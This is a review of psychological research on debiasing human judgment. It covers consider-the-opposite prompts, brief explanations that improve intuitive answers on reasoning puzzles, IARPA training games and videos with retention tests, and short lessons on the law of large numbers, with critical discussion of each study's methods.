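In *Designing to Debias*, Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger test, an online experiment with 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom. Participants read two made-up scenarios. In one, they set the maximum number of days staff could take to answer a citizen's email, and in the other they rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100. Each scenario contained a high or low number that could act as an anchor. Before answering, half of the participants had to give two reasons why that number was too high or too low.

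| Judgment | Gap between high-anchor and low-anchor groups | Gap after people gave reasons against the anchor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the car, in the study by Mussweiler and colleagues | 1,043 marks | 347 marks | 67% |
| Days allowed for answering an email | 20.0 | 13.8 | 31% |
| Performance rating | 18.6 points | 9.8 points | 47% |

Both the high-anchor and the low-anchor groups moved in the right direction in both scenarios, with standardized effects ranging from 0.23 for low performance ratings to 0.76 for high ones. Managers and other employees also responded differently. When the email scenario suggested a long deadline, giving reasons against it led employees to set a shorter one but had no clear effect on managers. After a low performance rating, only the managers changed their answers. Nagtegaal and colleagues hadn't predicted these differences and had too few people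 in each subgroup to detect small effects, so the differences may not replicate.

Results were weaker in a study of how companies rate their suppliers. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, Wong (2024) asked 406 people with experience of this work to score a supplier from 1 to 9 on cost, quality, service and delivery. They first saw the supplier's cost score from a year earlier, which was either 2 or 8. Some also had to give two reasons why the old score was too low or too high.

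After a high score, giving reasons lowered the new ratings for cost and quality by about half a point each, and the average stated chance of using the supplier again from 74% to 68%. It didn't reliably change the ratings for service and delivery, or any of the judgments that followed a low score. Even the three positive results are doubtful, because Wong appears to have used one-sided tests, which count only a change in the predicted direction, and none would be significant on an ordinary two-sided test.

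A different exercise worked better against low scores. Before seeing the old score, some participants imagined the best and worst suppliers they could and placed them at the two ends of the scale. This raised all four ratings and increased the stated chance of using the supplier again from 60% to 72%.

There is even less evidence from social work. Featherston, Shlonsky and colleagues (2019), in *Interventions to Mitigate Bias in Social Work Decision-Making*, searched ten databases and found only four relevant studies. In the one that tested considering the opposite, the method had no effect on decisions. This is a reason not to assume that results from price estimates and quiz questions carry over to decisions about people's lives, though a single study can't show that the method fails in social work.

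### Will people ask themselves?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told people to consider the opposite just before they made a judgment, and often told them which way to argue. The car experts were told that the price was too high or too low, and the British officials and supplier raters were told the same about their numbers. Outside an experiment, a person who sees a misleading number may not suspect it, and may not know whether to adjust up or down.

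An organisation can partly solve this by putting the question on a form, for example by having managers write down two reasons against last year's rating before they enter a new one. That changes the situation more than it changes the manager, who may go back to the old habit once the form is gone. And because the form prompts the manager to think again, the manager's own policy on when to deliberate stays the same.

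Some evidence that people later use the method unprompted comes from training games that teach it alongside other methods. In the business-case study described earlier, Sellier and colleagues analysed what graduate students wrote about their decisions. Students who had already played the game seemed to test their favoured hypothesis in a less one-sided way, though other parts of the game may explain this.

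Hirt and Markman suggested a stricter test of whether the habit carries over to unrelated questions. People would explain a win by the Expos and then one by a team in a different league, whose win has no bearing on the Expos' chances. If they still became less sure of the Expos, they would have picked up a general tendency to consider alternatives. That would show only that the tendency lasts for a few minutes. To find out whether people learn to use the method on their own, researchers would have to teach them the three steps, wait a few weeks, and then give them a misleading number without any reminder. They could then check whether people look for reasons against the number and whether their estimates become more accurate.

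## Short explanations that change the first answer

People have to apply "consider the opposite" each time they make a judgment. A short explanation of one kind of problem might save them that effort. Once they see why the ball in the bat-and-ball problem can't cost 10 cents, the right answer to similar problems may come to mind immediately.

### Answering the same problem twice

An ordinary test can't show whether this has happened, because people who override the default and people who have replaced it both answer correctly. The two-response method, which Burič also used, distinguishes them by having people answer quickly at first and then again without time pressure.

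*Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) used it with problems like this one. A study contains 996 businessmen and 4 firemen. Person K, picked at random, is brave. Is K more likely to be a businessman or a fireman?

Many people say fireman because firemen are supposed to be brave. But if 80% of firemen and only 20% of businessmen are brave, the group contains about 3 brave firemen and 199 brave businessmen, so K is almost certainly a businessman. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect because it ignores the base rates, which here are the numbers of firemen and businessmen in the group.

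Each problem went as follows:

1. The names of the two groups appeared, followed by a grid with four crosses in it, which people had to memorise.
2. They read that K was brave, then saw the numbers and had three seconds to choose an answer.
3. They said how confident they were and picked out the grid they had memorised from a set of four.
4. They saw the same problem again and answered with no deadline and nothing to memorise.

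Boissin and colleagues discarded about a sixth of the trials because people who missed the deadline or picked the wrong grid might have been deliberating. Each remaining trial gave one of four possible pairs of answers.

| First answer | Second answer | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The default stands |
| Wrong | Right | Deliberation overrides the default |
| Right | Right | The right answer comes to mind without deliberation |
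| Right | Wrong | The person guessed at first, or talked themselves out of the right answer |

If training strengthens override, wrong-then-right pairs should become more common. If it replaces the default, people should be right both times.

### Three explained problems

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, first tried a short explanation with the bat-and-ball problem. They disguised the problem, for example as a question about an office with 150 pens and pencils in total and 100 more pens than pencils. The explanation gave the right answer and showed that the tempting one leads to the wrong total. It contained no algebra and no shortcut such as "halve your first guess".

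In the second of the three studies, 47 people worked through three problems with explanations, and 43 controls solved the same problems without them. Correct first answers rose from 8% to 54% in the trained group and from 5% to 11% among controls. Hardly any of the trained group's improvement in final answers came from correcting wrong first answers more often. The share of trials on which their first and final answers were both right rose from 6% to 52%, while the share on which they corrected a wrong first answer rose only from 7% to 10%.

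The mistake in the bat-and-ball problem may be easy to correct, since nobody is attached to the belief that a ball costs 10 cents. People may hold on to stereotypes more firmly, so in 2022 Boissin and colleagues tested training on base-rate problems. They randomly assigned 101 people to a control group or a trained group, which again got three problems with explanations.

| Group | First answers right, before | First answers right, after | Second answers right, before | Second answers right, after |
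|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (50 people) | 27.0% | 75.3% | 53.5% | 86.3% |
| Control (51 people) | 39.6% | 45.8% | 59.6% | 70.2% |

Correct first answers rose by 48.3 percentage points in the trained group and by 6.2 among controls. The trained group happened to start lower, so part of its larger gain may be catching up, but it also finished almost 30 points ahead. In the trained group, trials with both answers right became 48 points more common, and trials with a wrong first answer and a right second answer became about 16 points less common. Apparently, some people who used to correct themselves now got the answer right the first time.

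Another experiment used problems like the one about Linda, in which people have to see that someone is more likely to be a cashier than both a cashier and a computer hacker. First answers improved from 16% to 60% correct with training, and from 15% to 18% without it. Before training, the same people did even worse when they could take their time, with under 5% correct. More time to think may have made them rely more on the stereotype, or some of the hurried answers may have been lucky guesses.

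A correct first answer still doesn't prove that training has replaced the old default. People who solve the original bat-and-ball problem without a time limit usually take over half a minute, but the eight seconds allowed here may be enough for someone who has just learned the procedure. The base-rate results are more convincing because people had only three seconds to answer. Even then, the method records only the answer people give, and they may have thought of the old one too. Boissin and colleagues suggest that both answers come to mind and that training makes the correct one stronger. If so, the old default would remain after training, but people would usually give the correct answer instead.

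### What is left after two months

Boissin and colleagues invited the trained people back two months later and gave them new problems before any further explanation.

| Problem | People retested | First answers right before training | Just after | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 34 of 47 | 6.4% | 57.8% | 40.0% |
| Base rates | 34 of 50 | 28.2% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
| Linda-type | 41 of 46 | 13.5% | 63.0% | 42.7% |

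People kept roughly three fifths of the gain in first answers for all three kinds of problem, which is a lot for a lesson of less than five minutes. Those who came back had not started out better than those who didn't, so the results don't seem to come from the most able people returning.

However, the retest had no control group, and the original controls could not have served as one because they had read the explanations at the end of the first session. Some of the lasting improvement may therefore come from having seen such problems before. The partial relapse and the slips that experts make under time pressure both fit the idea that the old default survives training.

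A second round of explanations raised the share of correct first answers back to about its earlier peak on the base-rate and Linda-type problems. On the bat-and-ball problem, the share rose past its earlier peak to 70%.

### Practice, feedback and further explanations

Trained people also had more practice by the end, but practice alone does little. In *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem, mixed with easier problems, in a session of up to an hour without feedback. Of the 62, 38 got nearly all 50 wrong and 14 were right from the first problem.

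The remaining 10 began with wrong answers but worked out the solution on their own before the 20th problem. Most of them corrected a wrong first answer just once, and from then on their first answers were usually right too. So once someone understands the problem, they can very quickly go from overriding a wrong first answer to starting with a right one. Most people lacked that understanding and didn't gain it in 50 attempts.

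Telling people that they were wrong doesn't help most of them either. In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020) had people solve 15 bat-and-ball problems in three blocks and, during the middle block, told half of them whether each answer was right. On average, this feedback had no significant effect beyond that of repetition. The few people who improved tended to be those who had slowed down on the misleading problems from the start and who thought for longer after hearing that they were wrong. Feedback seems to help people who are already close to noticing the difficulty, much as a hint without an explanation does.

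An explanation helps more people, but a single session doesn't help everyone. After the 2021 training, about a third of the trained group kept giving wrong answers to the bat-and-ball problems, though they may still have learned something. Before training, people were about 5 points less confident in a wrong first answer to a misleading problem than in a correct first answer to an easy one. This gap grew to 30 points after training, but only to 12 among controls. So some people seem to have learned to sense the conflict without learning to resolve it. The evidence for this was weak in the base-rate experiment and absent with the Linda-type problems.

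More sessions appear to help people who don't benefit from the first. Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (*Boosting debiasing*, 2024) recruited 120 adults for a study of repeated training on all three kinds of problem, with two sessions within a week and a third two months later. Most people gave correct first answers after one session, and almost everyone benefited with the additional training. The effects were still there after two months.

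Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Adieu Bias*, repeated the single session with 147 French speakers. Correct first answers rose from 38% to 83% in the trained group and from 33% to 39% among controls, and only 16% of trained people stayed with the wrong answers throughout. The participants were unpaid volunteers and 92% had a university degree, so they may have been unusually keen and well prepared. Almost two thirds had met the bat-and-ball problem before, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

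Boissin and colleagues point out that nobody learns algebra in five minutes. Their participants had practised such equations at school, so the short explanation probably worked by showing them that something they already knew was relevant. If so, the method should work less well where people have never learned the rule, as with the breast-cancer problem that well-paid students in Nairobi failed to solve.

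### The gains stay with the trained problem

In the 2022 base-rate experiment, Boissin and colleagues also tested people on three kinds of problem that the explanations hadn't covered:

- neutral base-rate problems, in which the description favours neither group, such as whether a young person from a group of 996 girls and 4 boys is a boy or a girl;
- Linda-type problems;
- trick questions, such as what place you are in if you overtake the car in fifth place (the answer is fifth).

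Trained people improved no more than controls on any of the other tasks. Training on Linda-type problems didn't improve answers to base-rate problems either, and the bat-and-ball training didn't help with trick questions or simple arithmetic.

These tests could easily have missed a small benefit. People solved only one Linda-type problem and one trick question before training, and one of each afterwards. Neutral problems are easy for most people who have time to think, which left little room for improvement in the second answers. Boissin and colleagues also kept their explanations short and didn't use methods known to encourage transfer, such as comparing problems that look different but share a structure. Still, the same people who gained 48 points on new problems of the trained kind showed no sign of reasoning better in general.

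In 2021, Boissin and colleagues suggested that this may be unavoidable, because a fast response links one kind of situation to one kind of answer, and strengthening that link doesn't change the others. A practical solution would be to give people a set of short lessons on the problems they meet most often. Franiatte, De Neys and Boissin (2026), in *Can we train better medical intuition?*, recommend such training for health professionals, who often have to decide under pressure. But a teacher would have to know in advance which problems mislead doctors, and doctors would have to recognise those problems among the details of a real case, a skill that puzzles with two numbers and one adjective don't test.

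### A sound intuition or a convenient trick

Boissin and colleagues say that training gives people "sound" intuitions, but people could also have raised their scores by learning a trick that happens to give the right answer.

People had not simply learned to distrust their first thought and choose whatever felt wrong. Boissin and colleagues checked this by including problems where the tempting answer is correct. For example, if a brave person is drawn from a group of 996 firemen and 4 businessmen, the description and the group sizes both suggest a fireman. About 96% of first answers to these problems were right.

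Another trick would be to halve the number that comes to mind in bat-and-ball problems. Anyone who always did this would get the wrong answer when asked how many pencils are in an office with 150 pens and pencils, 100 of which are pens, but people almost always answered 50, which is correct. They might have been halving only when they saw the words "more than", so Boissin and colleagues devised a harder check. People had to find the price of one ball when a bat and two balls cost $2.60 in total and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. The tempting answer is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30, but the right answer is 15.

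Correct first answers to such problems rose by 23 points in the trained group and by 6 among controls. Many people had therefore learned more than the halving trick, although the gain was only half as large as on the ordinary version. People who had benefited from the training gave fewer halving answers than before, while those who hadn't tended to give more, so some of them did misapply the trick.

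The base-rate results are harder to defend. The larger group was the right answer in every base-rate problem that Boissin and colleagues used, including the neutral problems and the ones where the stereotype was correct. Someone who had learned just to pick the larger group would have got them all right. Similarly, someone could have avoided the error in the Linda-type problems by rejecting any answer that contained "and".

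Boissin and colleagues reply that if people had learned to pick the bigger number, they should have improved on the neutral problems too. This argument is somewhat convincing for hurried answers, but less so for unhurried ones, which were mostly right anyway. Boissin and colleagues also accept that a correct first answer need not involve the same reasoning as a deliberate one.

Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, give a reason to take such tricks seriously. They studied arguments like these:

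- If John is hungry, he has eaten too little. John is hungry. So he has eaten too little.
- If John is hungry, he has eaten too little. John has eaten too little. So he is hungry.

Only the first argument is valid, since John might eat too little and still not be hungry. But both conclusions repeat words from the premises, which makes the arguments look good. Ghasemi and colleagues compared these arguments with versions that had the opposite conclusions, for example that John is full. On some trials people judged whether the conclusion followed, and on others only whether it was believable.

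In the second of two experiments, 130 students took a lesson in logic and had up to three attempts to score 90% on a test. Before the lesson, when judging the logic of invalid arguments, they accepted versions with matching words an estimated 93 percentage points more often than the others. After the lesson, the difference was 21 points. But matching words still swayed their judgments of believability about as much as before. Ghasemi and colleagues conclude that what looks like an intuitive grasp of logic is often a response to matching words, and that training in logic does little to change that response.

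These experiments show that people following a superficial cue can look as if they are following a rule, unless researchers include problems where the cue and the rule lead to different answers. They don't show that Boissin and colleagues' participants relied on such a cue. People asked to judge whether a conclusion is believable have no reason to apply a rule about validity, however well they know it. The people in these experiments also had no deadline, so their judgments were not first answers in the same sense.

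### Using the rule where it doesn't apply

A person who understands base rates knows when not to follow them. Suppose a group has 70 businessmen and 30 firemen, and again 20% of the businessmen and 80% of the firemen are brave. The group has 14 brave businessmen and 24 brave firemen, so a brave person is more likely to be a fireman, as the stereotype suggests. Choosing the larger group would give the wrong answer.

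In a group of 996 businessmen and 4 firemen, bravery would have to be more than 249 times as common among the firemen for a brave person to be more likely a fireman. Boissin and colleagues chose such lopsided groups, and avoided descriptions that would outweigh the numbers, so that nobody could dispute the right answer. If a person from a group of 996 men and 4 women is pregnant, for example, the numbers no longer matter. This was a sensible way to measure neglect of base rates, but it meant their experiments couldn't detect too much reliance on them.

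Base rates can also be irrelevant. Suppose a study includes 996 women and 4 men, but the researchers interview equal numbers of each in the first week, and Jo is one of the people interviewed that week. Before we read a description of Jo, Jo is as likely to be a man as a woman, so the answer should depend on the description. Untrained people sometimes use the irrelevant numbers anyway. When 86 psychology students solved problems of this kind, about a quarter of their answers were based on those numbers, and students who used base rates when they mattered were also more likely to use them when they didn't. A lesson that stresses the numbers could make this mistake more common.

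Teaching people a rule need not make them overuse it. In the 1980s, Geoffrey Fong and colleagues taught people the law of large numbers, which says that large samples are a better guide than small ones. They included problems in which the sample was large but biased, and so a poor guide. Training led people to use the rule more often where it applied, but not where it didn't. But those people had time to think. The risk may be greater when a rule has become a first answer, because people then don't stop to check whether it fits.

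### Warning people about the tempting answer

Boissin and colleagues explained both the correct reasoning and which wrong answer was tempting and why. The French psychologists Olivier Houdé and Sylvain Moutier had tried to separate these two parts in the 1990s. They thought that people often know enough logic but fail to inhibit, or hold back, a response that comes to mind.

In the test, people had to arrange coloured shapes to break a rule such as "if there is not a red square on the left, there is a yellow circle on the right". Most put a red square on the left and a yellow circle on the right, because the rule mentions them. That doesn't break the rule, which only applies when the shape on the left is not a red square. A blue square on the left and a green circle on the right would break it.

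Houdé and Moutier trained people on a different task, a card puzzle like the one about even numbers and green cards, where people are also tempted to choose whatever the rule mentions. Some learned only the logic of the puzzle, while others were also warned about this temptation and practised resisting it. When they returned to the shapes, the second group did much better and the first improved little.

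The training carried over to a task that looked different, unlike Boissin and colleagues' explanations. Both tasks tempt people into the same error, though, whereas base-rate problems and questions about car races have little in common. People may be able to apply a warning about an error to any problem that tempts them into it. Houdé and Moutier didn't ask for a hurried first answer, so their participants may still have felt drawn to the red square and learned to resist it.

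## Training games and videos, retested weeks later

Short explanations improved people's answers to one kind of problem and did little for others. Training that covers several biases, each in several kinds of problem, might carry over better to new problems. In the early 2010s, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for games and videos that gave this broader training. A presidential commission had concluded in 2005 that American analysts were so sure Iraq had weapons of mass destruction that they often dismissed contrary evidence.

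### How the games work

In *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour who is caught up in her employer's fraud. The game deals with confirmation bias, the bias blind spot (thinking that one is less biased than other people) and the fundamental attribution error (explaining what people do by their character when their situation explains it better). Each of its three levels follows the same pattern:

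1. The player makes decisions that tend to bring out the biases.
2. Experts explain the biases, give examples from professional life and suggest ways to avoid them.
3. The player learns how biased their own decisions were.
4. The player solves practice problems and finds out at once whether the answers were right.

In one lesson on confirmation bias, a cook replaces three of a cake's usual ingredients, for example using honey instead of sugar, and the cake turns out well. The game teaches players to test whether the honey was the reason by baking another cake with sugar while keeping the other two changes. If that cake is just as good, the honey didn't matter.

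A second game has the same format and covers anchoring, social projection (assuming that other people share one's own views) and the habit of judging probability by resemblance, which leads to errors in the Linda and base-rate problems. It warns players about these biases and also supplies missing mindware by teaching rules of logic and statistics.

Each game takes about an hour. IARPA also produced a 30-minute video on each set of biases, in which a narrator defines them, shows people committing them and suggests remedies. Viewers get no practice and no feedback on their own answers.

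### Two and three months later

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Carey Morewedge and colleagues compared the games with the videos in two experiments, in which 481 people in Pittsburgh completed the training. Everyone took a test before the training, another straight afterwards and a third online 8 or 12 weeks later, with different questions each time.

| Training | Drop in bias straight afterwards | Drop in bias at the last test |
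|---|---|---|
| First game | 46.25% | 34.76% (8 weeks) |
| First video | 18.60% | 20.10% (8 weeks) |
| Second game | 31.94% | 23.57% (12 weeks) |
| Second video | 25.70% | 19.20% (12 weeks) |

People who played the games kept about three quarters of their improvement, though about a fifth of participants missed the last test. The lasting effects varied by bias. After 12 weeks, the second video's effect on social projection had almost disappeared, while both the game and the video still had a large effect on judging by resemblance. In the first experiment, half the players played only the first level, and they did about as well as those who finished the game.

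The videos were better at teaching people to name the biases. Straight after the training, people who had watched the first video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases, compared with 59 for people who had played the game. Both groups had started at about 35. The players still gave less biased answers than the viewers, so people who can recognise a bias in someone else's story don't necessarily avoid it themselves.

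Morewedge and colleagues also claim that the training worked across different kinds of problem. Their test of confirmation bias used three kinds that the game taught and three that it didn't, such as judging whether two things go together. On the taught kinds, people improved by an effect size of 0.78 at first, but only 0.24 after eight weeks. On the untaught kinds, they improved by 0.79 at first and 0.65 after eight weeks.

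Oddly, the improvement seemed to last better on problems the game had left out, although the difference at eight weeks wasn't statistically reliable once Morewedge and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores. Players may have learned a general habit of looking for evidence against their ideas. Or they may have improved on every kind of problem because they were taking a similar test for the second and third time. Neither experiment included an untrained group, so the results can't separate these explanations.

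*Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning* (Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2020) added an untrained group to a test of the second game and video. The 277 participants took a test of the three biases, then played the game, watched the video, watched someone else play, or took a five-minute break. They then took another version of the test.

| Between the two tests | Improvement (effect size) |
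|---|---|
| Five-minute break | 0.38 |
| Watching the video | 1.52 |
| Watching someone else play the game | 1.86 |
| Playing the game | 2.00 |

These effect sizes compare people with their own earlier scores, so they tend to be larger than ones that compare separate groups. They suggest that practice explains only a small part of the immediate gain. Practice alone reduced only the errors that come from judging by resemblance. However, Yoon and colleagues didn't test confirmation bias or retest anyone weeks later.

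The people who watched someone else play heard feedback on that person's answers but none on their own. They still improved almost as much as the players and did clearly worse only on social projection. Morewedge and colleagues had suggested that the games beat the videos because of personal feedback and practice, but watching someone else make mistakes and get corrected may be enough to produce much of the effect.

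### What the scores leave out

Yoon and colleagues' scoring gives full marks to people who overcorrect for a bias. One question asked whether it is good that Supreme Court justices serve for life, and what percentage of Americans would agree with the participant's answer. In opinion polls, 60% had said it isn't good. A participant who said the same and guessed that 92% of Americans agreed would score 0.2 out of 1, because people who project their views onto others overestimate agreement. A guess of 60% would score 1, but so would a guess of 10%, which is far less accurate than 92%. The anchoring questions had the same weakness, since an estimate also got full marks if the right answer lay between it and the anchor.

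A lower score for the bias blind spot is also hard to interpret, because people can lower it just by rating themselves as more biased, which is natural after an hour of hearing about their biases. This humility might make people check their answers more often, but a lower score doesn't show that they make better decisions.

### A test that students didn't recognise

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) ran a stricter test in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, using the car-racing business case mentioned earlier, which calls for an actual decision. The business school HEC Paris offered graduate students a free session with the Terry Hughes game, and nearly all volunteered. They also had to solve the case in one of their ordinary courses. Different staff ran the game session and the case, and the course outline didn't mention the case.

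In the case, the student leads a racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing and having the engine fail during the race are both expensive. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed before, with no apparent pattern. Another graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures at which it didn't fail. Only someone who compares the two can see that failure is almost certain in the cold weather on the day of the race. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

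Sellier and colleagues analysed the decisions of 290 students, after leaving out 26 who weren't certain that the case was new to them. Of the 182 who had already played the game, 58.8% chose to race, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't, a difference of 13.4 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, because the data are compatible with the odds of racing being anywhere from 8% to 67% lower among students who had played.

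Chance didn't decide who played the game first. The students picked their own sessions, so better decision-makers may have signed up earlier. Trained students did score slightly higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, with 2.44 out of 3 compared with 2.18, although the game itself may have caused this. Sellier and colleagues give two reasons to think that such differences don't explain the result:

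- The effect remained after they adjusted for reflection scores, grades, work experience and other characteristics.
- It also appeared among the 50 students who had played within a day of solving the case. Half of those who played just before it chose to race, compared with 86% of those who played just after.

These checks make the result more credible, but they can't rule out every difference between early and late players, as random assignment would. Sellier and colleagues also didn't register their analysis plan in advance.

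It is less clear how long the effect lasted. Among students who had played at most 11 days earlier, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played 43 to 52 days earlier. The difference wasn't significant, and Sellier and colleagues conclude that the effect was no weaker after the longer delay. But only 57 students had waited that long, and their 9-point advantage over untrained students wouldn't be significant on its own, so the figures are consistent with either a lasting effect or a fading one.

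### Better reasoning or more caution?

The students had to justify their decisions in writing. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07 for untrained students, but they didn't give reliably more arguments against it. So the game seems to have worked differently from "consider the opposite". Sellier and colleagues suggest that it made students less inclined to build a case for the tempting option, though they accept that students may have come up with their arguments after deciding.

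Trained students also paid no more attention to temperature in their answers, although the temperature is what makes racing a bad idea. The game may therefore have made them more cautious without helping more of them to find the pattern. Sellier and colleagues tested this explanation and found that trained students were less confident in their decisions, but that the drop in confidence didn't explain why they raced less. This doesn't rule out caution, because a person can be confident that the cautious option is right. A second case, with graphs that favoured racing, would have been a better test, because caution would then have led students to the wrong answer.

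### Nineteen per cent, and what it means

Published accounts of the experiment give different figures for the size of the effect. A fall from 72.2% to 58.8% is 13.4 points, or 19% of the original figure. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19% on the publisher's website but 29% in the journal's typeset version. *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a news item from the publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, also gives 29%, as does *Rewiring decision-making* (Sellier, Morewedge and Scopelliti, 2024). The higher figure doesn't follow from the percentages in the paper and looks like an error that the publisher corrected in one place, apparently without issuing a separate notice.

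Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, misread the lower figure, 19%, as the share of students who showed transfer, and say that such a low number can't count as a substantial effect. The experiment doesn't show which students transferred the training. About 28 in 100 students withdrew from the race without training, and about 41 in 100 withdrew with it. If the training caused the whole difference, it changed the decision for a net 13 students in 100, or about one in five of those who would otherwise have raced. That is a useful effect for a session of less than two hours, though most trained students still made the wrong choice.

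The mistake doesn't undermine the rest of the review. Korteling and colleagues looked for experiments that retested people at least two weeks after training, or that measured real behaviour in a setting unlike the training. They found 12 suitable papers. Eleven tested games or videos, mostly from the IARPA programme and aimed at the same few biases. Only the Paris experiment tested far transfer. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves real-life decisions, and add that biases rooted in the brain's structure and evolutionary past would be hard to train away.

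This verdict is fair for far transfer, where a single experiment without random assignment is weak evidence. It is rather harsh on retention, since most of the papers found that some improvement remained after one to three months. The review also left out research that measured improvement in general reasoning rather than in a named bias, including some of Fong's work on teaching statistics.

### Does the training wear off?

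Results weeks later depend on the game, the bias and the comparison group. Korteling and colleagues describe an independent evaluation by Rhodes and colleagues (2017), who tested five of the IARPA games against a video on the same biases and an unrelated video. After eight weeks, four of the games did better than the video on biases. In a second experiment with three of the games, none did better than that video after 12 weeks.

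People who watched the unrelated video were also less biased after eight weeks, though they improved less than the players. Repeated testing may therefore explain some of the lasting improvement in other experiments, especially those without an untrained group, such as the ones by Morewedge and colleagues.

In another experiment that the review covers, Lee and colleagues (2016) compared a game, a slideshow and a combination of the two. After four weeks, the effects of the game alone and the slideshow alone had shrunk significantly, while the effect of the combination had not. Repetition may also help. In three of the four experiments on repetition that Korteling and colleagues cite, people who played a game twice ended up less biased than people who played it once, though often on only some of the biases.

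In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) got weaker results from a longer lesson without a game. They gave 100 Hungarian university students three hours of training in small groups and compared them with 54 who had none. For some biases, the students only heard explanations, examples and advice. For others, they also compared stories that looked different but contained the same error, worked out what the stories had in common, and recalled times when they had made the error themselves. Such comparisons had earlier helped people apply what they learned about negotiation to new situations.

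Four weeks later, the comparison exercise had improved students' combined score on four statistical problems, including one that tested whether they allowed for sample size. Explanations alone did not reliably improve the score, but the difference between the two methods wasn't significant. Neither method had a detectable effect on anchoring, overconfidence or the other three biases tested.

Aczel and colleagues suggest that the statistical errors come mainly from missing mindware, which a lesson can supply, whereas avoiding the other biases depends more on holding back a tempting response. That fits Stanovich's list of requirements. But they measured each bias with only one question before the training and one after, so they could easily have missed a modest improvement in the other biases.

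### National risk analysts

Most of these experiments used students or volunteers, who may have had more to learn than professionals do. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested analysts who estimate the risk of floods, pandemics, terrorism and other threats to a European country. They had usable answers from 56 analysts, more than half of the country's national risk analysts, and 116 master's students.

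The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a short lecture followed by the car-racing case, which participants worked through as a group. It reduced confirmation bias by about the same amount in analysts and students, both on questions about national risks and on everyday ones. The analysts benefited even though they started out less biased and had less room to improve, and some bias remained in both groups.

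Heerma van Voss and colleagues tested people only on the day of the training and had no untrained group. They asked two kinds of question that the Terry Hughes game teaches, the card puzzle and the search for a cause, and didn't test forecasts that the analysts had to make at work. The experiment therefore shows that professionals can improve on such questions, at least briefly, but not that their risk assessments get better.

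After the training, the analysts and students still thought they were less biased than other people, though by a little less than before. How biased people thought they were had no detectable connection with how much confirmation bias they showed. People whose view of themselves changed more also did not improve more on the other questions. This is another reason not to treat a smaller blind spot as better judgment.

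### Kahneman's objection

Kahneman doubted that this kind of training would help people outside the classroom. In a 2018 interview that Sellier and colleagues quote, he said long training might teach people to reason when something cues them to, but "the world doesn't provide cues". He thought most people forget the rules in the heat of an argument.

The Paris experiment is evidence against the strongest version of this view, because the students made better decisions with nothing to remind them of the game. The training also carried over further than the short explanations did. But the case may have been more familiar to the students than it looks, because the game had taught them to ask what happens when a suspected cause is absent, and solving the case depended on looking at the races in which the engine didn't fail.

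The students did have a cue to think carefully, as people do when they take an intelligence test, because they were working on a written case in a business course, with graphs to study and a decision to justify. The experiment tested whether they would apply their training without a reminder of it, but not whether they would stop to think without a cue. Kahneman had in mind a manager in a heated meeting, who has to do both.

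Evidence about everyday decisions is much weaker. Aczel and colleagues asked their trained students whether what they had learned had changed any of their decisions in daily life. Of those who had done the comparison exercise for the statistical problems, 58% said yes, compared with 32% of those who had only heard the problems explained. People may want to believe that three hours of training changed them, and nobody checked whether the changed decisions were any better.

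## Courses in schools, universities and medicine

Unlike the games, which dealt with a few named biases, courses in schools and universities more often cover general rules, such as those of statistics, which teachers hope students will use outside class. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett argue in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* that twentieth-century psychologists dismissed this hope on rather thin evidence. Some of the best evidence that students can apply such rules more widely comes from teaching the law of large numbers, the rule about sample size described earlier.

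### Twenty-five minutes on sample size

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, gave short lessons on the law of large numbers to adults and high-school students in New Jersey. Some people read four pages about sampling and watched an experimenter draw 1, 4 and then 25 gumballs at a time from an urn in which 70% were blue. Larger samples tended to come closer to 70% blue. Others read three worked examples instead, and a third group did both, which took about 25 minutes.

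All 347 participants then wrote answers to everyday problems. In one, a man called Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which pays better. A participant using good statistical reasoning would point out that Keith has seen only a handful of results.

| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those answers that used it well |
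|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition of the rule | 44% | 58% |
| Reading and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

The one-sentence definition made no reliable difference, so the longer lessons seem to have done more than remind people of something they already knew.

The worked examples all concerned things that people can measure, such as results in sport, but they helped just as much with problems about slot machines and with personal judgments, such as which college a student would like better. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, Fong and colleagues varied the kind of example and again found that people improved no more on the kind they had studied than on the others.

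Some kinds of problem were still much harder than others. People gave statistical answers to 75% of the problems that obviously involved chance, 48% of those about measurable things and only 33% of those about personal judgments. But once they thought of using statistics, they did so about equally well on all three kinds, so the hard part seems to be noticing that a statistical rule applies.

The training caused little misuse of the rule. On three of the seven problems that tested for misuse, about 16% of trained people wrongly criticized the sample size, compared with about 10% of untrained people. The other four problems showed no such gap.

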